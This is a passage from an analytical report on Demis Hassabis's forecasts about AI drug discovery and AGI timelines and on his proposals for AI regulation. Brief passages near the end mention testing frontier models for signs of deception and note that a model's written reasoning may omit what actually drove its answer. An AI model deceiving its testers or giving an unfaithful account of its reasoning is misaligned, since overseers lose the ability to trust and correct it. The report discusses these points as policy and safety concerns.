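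Five years without a human trial is not unusual, because a single project normally takes 3 to 6 years and the company had to build its tools first. It hasn't said when it chose the targets for its leading candidates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long its discovery work takes. A first trial would show that the company can produce a drug fit to test in people, but outsiders would still need to know when the project started to tell whether it did so in months.

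### Rentosertib and other AI-designed drugs

Insilico Medicine has published much more about its leading drug, rentosertib, which is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease progressively scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico's software first ranked possible targets using data from diseased tissue, scientific papers and patents, and picked a protein called TNIK that few researchers had considered for this disease. A second program then generated molecules to block it.

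*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took roughly 18 months to go from discovering the target to naming a preclinical candidate. This usually takes 2.5 to 4 years by the company's estimate, or 4 to 5 years according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, so AI may have saved between 1 and 3.5 years. The drug, rentosertib, entered phase 1 about 30 months after Insilico identified the target, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. That is only slightly faster than the quickest conventional projects, which take about three years.

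A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough for further testing. The next trial, phase 2a, randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. The main aim was to check safety, and side effects were about equally common in every group. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

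A difference of about 119 mL is promising, because approved drugs can slow the loss of lung function but do not reverse the disease. However, each group had only about 18 patients, so one or two unusual cases could shift the average noticeably. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that lasts years. The review *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium as rare side effects.

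In July 2026, Insilico announced a phase 3 trial that will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reported that the company expects first results by December 2029 and possible approval by September 2030. The results will take more than three years mainly because the company needs until November 2028 to enrol everyone.

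Insilico identified TNIK, rentosertib's target, at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come after about 10 years and 9 months. If the company had found its candidate in three months instead of 18, it would still have needed about nine and a half years, or 88 per cent of that time. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work until a candidate is found, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

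No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest, according to AIAIAI.FYI, is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Other candidates have failed. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect. A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI did not get past an early trial.

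### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The main count of successes comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, whose results appear in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. They found that 75 compounds from AI-focused companies had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded (about 87 per cent), compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 per cent. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, which is about average for the industry.

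Ten drugs are far too few to show whether AI helps in phase 2. With four successes in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12 to 74 per cent, which would fit either a serious problem or a major improvement. The interval for phase 1 is roughly 68 to 97 per cent, so the advantage there is probably not just luck. More recently, the health data company IQVIA (2026) found a good but less striking phase 1 success rate of 75 per cent for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years.

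A plausible explanation for the difference between the phases is that they test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, meaning whether people tolerate it and how it moves through the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps against the disease. AI design could make molecules much better without improving the choice of target. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, doubt that AI deserves all the credit even in phase 1, because most AI-derived programmes work with established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

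The table uses the FDA's rates to show how much an improvement in each phase would matter. It starts with 1,000 drugs entering phase 1 and assumes a phase 3 rate of 27.5 per cent, the middle of the FDA's range.

| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Drugs that pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's usual rates | 70% | 33% | 27.5% | 64 |
| Phase 1 at the rate for AI-discovered drugs | 87.5% | 33% | 27.5% | 79 |
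| Phase 2 rate doubled | 70% | 66% | 27.5% | 127 |
| Both improvements | 87.5% | 66% | 27.5% | 159 |

The improvement already seen in phase 1 would produce about a quarter more successful drugs. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group similarly expects a positive but modest net effect if phase 3 success rates stay the same. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would have a much larger effect. With both improvements, companies would need to test about six candidates for each success instead of 16. These improvements wouldn't shorten individual trials, but companies would waste less time and money on drugs that fail.

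### The case that biology is the bottleneck

Many people in the industry think Hassabis's forecast focuses on the wrong part of the process. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026), David Pearlman, who writes a newsletter on drug research, compares drug development to seven lanes of traffic approaching a single slow toll booth. AI gives a company a faster car, but the queue forms at the toll booth, where the drug still has to work in the body. Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI for drug discovery, reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. According to Pearlman, Booth expects an abundance of new drug candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problem.

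The arithmetic supports them as long as success rates stay the same, because twice as many candidates need twice as many phase 2 trials, and two-thirds of those trials still fail. IQVIA found that development timelines across the industry had lengthened again, matching the longest of the past decade. Most drugs now finishing development entered trials before the newest AI tools existed, so this finding is weak evidence about those tools, but it does show how little the rest of the process has sped up.

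The best reply is that better molecules fail less often. Isomorphic Labs wants to raise the chance of success as well as design drugs faster. A drug can fail in phase 2 because the target was wrong, or because side effects kept the dose too low to test the target properly. A more selective molecule would allow a higher dose and therefore a fairer test of the target. Better chemistry could thus raise the phase 2 success rate even if nobody understood the disease any better. How much it could do so depends on how many drugs fail because of the molecule itself, which the ten drugs in Jayatunga's count don't show.

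AI might also choose better targets, which would address the objection more directly. Rentosertib is the most promising example so far, but Verge's ALS drug shows that a target chosen with AI can fail like any other. Isomorphic Labs appears to accept that faster chemistry will not be enough. It plans to spend part of its $5 billion on clinical development and to work with partners to study how diseases arise.

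## The AGI timeline and the warnings about risk

The records do not support some later accounts that Hassabis predicted AGI in "five to ten years" as he accepted the Nobel Prize. In the Stockholm press footage, *Demis Hassabis explains what can be expected next with his groundbreaking discoveries*, he uses those words about drug discovery. He then calls AGI his "overarching dream" but gives no date for it. His telephone interview with Nobel Prize Outreach and his lecture slides do not give a date either. He told Axios in October 2024 that "we don't have to wait" for AGI, because existing AI could already transform drug discovery.

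If he did name a year, it was most likely in the recording of his lecture or in Murgia's (2024) Financial Times interview, *'It feels like a watershed moment for AI'*. They spoke a day after the announcement and discussed the path to AGI at length. No AGI date should be attributed to his Nobel remarks without a quotation from one of these sources.

### A date that moved closer

The many estimates Hassabis has given on other occasions do not follow a clear pattern. In May 2023 he said human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). Six weeks after the Nobel ceremony, he told Kantrowitz that no laboratory would reach AGI in 2025 (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). In December 2025 he gave Axios an estimate of five to ten years.

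Hassabis gave four more estimates in 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reported the first, from the 20VC podcast in April. The second comes from a talk at Stanford in May, which McDowell (2026) published in June with an automatic transcript that reads "20, 30 plus or minus a year", clearly meaning 2030. 澎湃新闻 gave the Stanford estimate as three to five years, or June 2029 to June 2031 counting from June 2026, which is almost the same range. In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* used a phrase much like the one from 2023. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reported the latest estimate, from a Wall Street Journal profile in October.

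| Date | Estimate | Calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Could be "just a few years" away | Too vague to convert | Bove |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 | Axios |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By April 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| July 2026 | "Probably only a few short years away" | Too vague to convert | Hassabis |
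| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Kanchwala |

The midpoint of his range was the middle of 2033 in December 2025 and the spring of 2029 in October 2026, so it moved about four years earlier in ten months. Some of that change may come from loose wording. On the April podcast, Hassabis said his view had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, and that "we're pretty much on track". That is hard to reconcile with the December 2025 estimate, in which 2030 was the earliest date. His 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 also conflicts with that estimate, because it would make 2030 the middle of his range. The October estimate is only a year or two earlier than Legg's 2010 prediction.

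His reasons explain why his AGI timeline shortened better than they explain by how much. At Stanford he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, had become useful in people's work that year, and that several advances had come sooner than he expected. In April, however, he still listed continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency as unsolved.

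### The definition and the Einstein test

Hassabis's wording suggests that he has not loosened his definition of AGI, a change that would make a closer date mean little. In his July 2026 essay and the October interview, he still required the full range of human cognitive abilities. On the 20VC podcast, he described his definition as consistent over the years, according to a transcript by versolexis. 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that he also refuses to count high scores on fixed tests of science, mathematics and programming as general intelligence.

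Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, thinks a "minimal AGI" is possible as early as 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. Hassabis gives a similar date, but for a different achievement. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS", and Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

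In February 2026, Hassabis proposed what he calls the Einstein test, which checks whether a system trained only on old texts can arrive at relativity. Reports disagree about the cut-off year for those texts. 程 and InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) give 1901, with the goal being Einstein's 1905 papers, which introduced special relativity and explained the photoelectric effect. Kanchwala gives 1911, with the goal being general relativity, from 1915.

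These tests differ because a system trained up to 1911 could draw on Einstein's papers on special relativity and his early work on gravity. It would still have to develop general relativity, which many physicists consider a greater leap than special relativity.

Either version would be hard to run fairly. People had written far less by 1901 than modern language models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little text rather than because it lacked originality. A success would be suspect if the training data included modern physics from a later edition or an editor's footnote.

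The test also doesn't fully match the definition. Almost no physicist working in 1905 could have passed it, so a system could match most people at everything and still fail. Hassabis could answer that Einstein had a human brain, and that the definition covers anything a human brain can do. But passing wouldn't show that a system meets the definition either, because it might derive relativity and still be unable to manage a long project or learn from its mistakes. The test is best understood as a check on the ability Hassabis considers furthest from being solved.

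### The warnings of 2024

Hassabis's warnings about AI in the Nobel period are much better documented than his timeline. *AI in wrong hands could be 'used for harm', warns Sir Demis* (Marshall, 2024) reports that at the London press conference on 9 October he called AI a "dual-purpose" technology that could do great good but that "bad actors" could use for harm. He said that the AI systems of the time were not dangerous but might become so as they approached human-level intelligence, and that research on the risks had to start "in a really big way". In his December lecture slides, he asked for "exceptional care and foresight" with AGI. He also gave a small example of such care, DeepMind's consultation with more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics about AlphaFold.

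By summer 2026, the US government was treating some AI models as a security risk. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that an export-control order in June had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid similar treatment, agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. These precautions show how seriously officials took the danger, but they are not evidence that the models had caused harm. Hassabis called current cyber risks "warning shots". He added that within 18 months, or by January 2028, open-source models beyond any government's control might have the same capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats.

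Hassabis was right in 2024 that the danger would grow, but he tied it to human-level intelligence, and the warning shots came before AGI as he defines it. A system that is skilled at breaking into computers is dangerous even if it lacks other abilities of the human mind.

In November 2024 Hassabis also predicted that within five years AI would stop being a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody can follow. His later remarks are discouraging. In his July 2026 essay, a third of the way through that period, he wrote that advances in AI were "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He proposed that models produce readable text so that people can follow their reasoning. That would help, but a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what led to its answer, so reading it is no substitute for understanding the network.

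Together, the two forecasts are also a cause for concern. If AGI arrives between October 2028 and October 2029, it could come up to 13 months before the date by which Hassabis expects people to understand how such systems work.

### Hassabis and Hinton on regulation

Agence France-Presse's *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation* reported that in Stockholm on 7 December 2024 Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton both insisted on strong regulation, though their quoted remarks differed. Hassabis asked for "fast and nimble regulations". He wanted governments to start from existing rules in areas such as healthcare and transport, watch how AI developed and adapt quickly. He thought the main difficulty was how fast AI moves.

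Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and warned that machines might one day outsmart people, was more worried about the regulators. "Governments are unwilling to regulate themselves when it comes to lethal autonomous weapons," he said, and he described an arms race among the big weapons suppliers, including the United States, China and Russia. He also said he wished he had thought about safety earlier.

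Faster rule-making helps if governments want to control a technology but cannot keep up with it, though it does little about weapons they want for themselves. Hassabis's later proposal for a standards body does not address Hinton's problem, since it deals with models that companies release and does not mention autonomous weapons.

### A standards body, and a warning against bad rules

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis said that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them. "It has to be international," he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that such rules start with one country.

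In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception, and would update its tests perhaps every three months. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was made. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of 2026.

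Hassabis's rivals quickly supported the plan. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". The plan exempts smaller developers whose models are not at the frontier, which weakens the charge that it would shut out competitors, although the rivals' support might suggest that the rules would suit big companies. The body's independence is a subtler problem, because the companies would provide most of its money and help write its first tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, and its independence would depend heavily on how soon it could do so.

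In September 2026 Hassabis supported calls to slow AI development. A month later he told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". He argued that laws written before people understand the technology will almost certainly be wrong. Kanchwala pointed out that this is in tension with Hassabis's reported warning in Dublin the week before that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards.

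Most of these positions fit together as a view about the form rules should take. Hassabis has consistently preferred expert tests that change with the technology to detailed, fixed laws; his word was "nimble" in 2024 and "fleet-footed" at Stanford in 2026. At Stanford he said that a rule written two years earlier would be "ancient history". A slowdown also fits this view, because it would give researchers time to learn what the rules should be.

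Hassabis wants the United States to regulate AI soon, with a test that models must pass to enter the American market, although he also says that even leading scientists could not agree on a short list of the checks AI needs. If rules must wait until people understand the technology, his own forecasts suggest that AGI may come first. His October remark is therefore a reasonable argument against rigid laws, but it would undercut his plan if read as an argument for waiting.

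### Warning of a race while running in it

Hassabis has spent years warning about a race to build AGI while leading one of the laboratories in it. In 2022 he advised against "moving fast and breaking things", according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. By 2026, when Google was one of the main competitors, he was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" the technology industry had perhaps ever seen.

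He answered this objection at Stanford. He said that with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best scientists could check each step. AGI might have taken ten years longer, but specialised systems such as AlphaFold would have brought benefits in the meantime. The success of chatbots ended that hope by turning general AI into a valuable product.

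Hassabis said the laboratories are now in a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two companies can each either test a model carefully or rush it out. A company that rushes gains customers if its rival is careful, and avoids losing ground if its rival rushes too. Each therefore does better by rushing, even though both would prefer that everyone took more care. Hassabis concluded that governments have to change the incentives.

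This explains why one laboratory might achieve little by stopping alone, and it supports a rule that binds everyone. His standards body would only partly provide such a rule, because its penalty is exclusion from the American market, which would not deter a Chinese company that sells elsewhere. Hassabis says the United States and China are in a second race on top of the commercial one.

The reply explains less well how the race began. Google researchers invented the transformer, which made chatbots possible. In Paris, Hassabis was proud that Google had published it, along with AlphaGo, and said that publishing such work "makes progress go faster". Open research has great benefits, but publishing the transformer also helped to create the competition he regrets.

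Hassabis has had less control over Google's pace since August 2026. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model, whose next flagship version was months late. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. Google DeepMind has since announced a DeepMind Institute to work on safety standards, and InternetUA lists independent testing 30 days before release among its first initiatives. Google could submit its own models to such tests without waiting for its rivals, though this could delay each release by up to a month.
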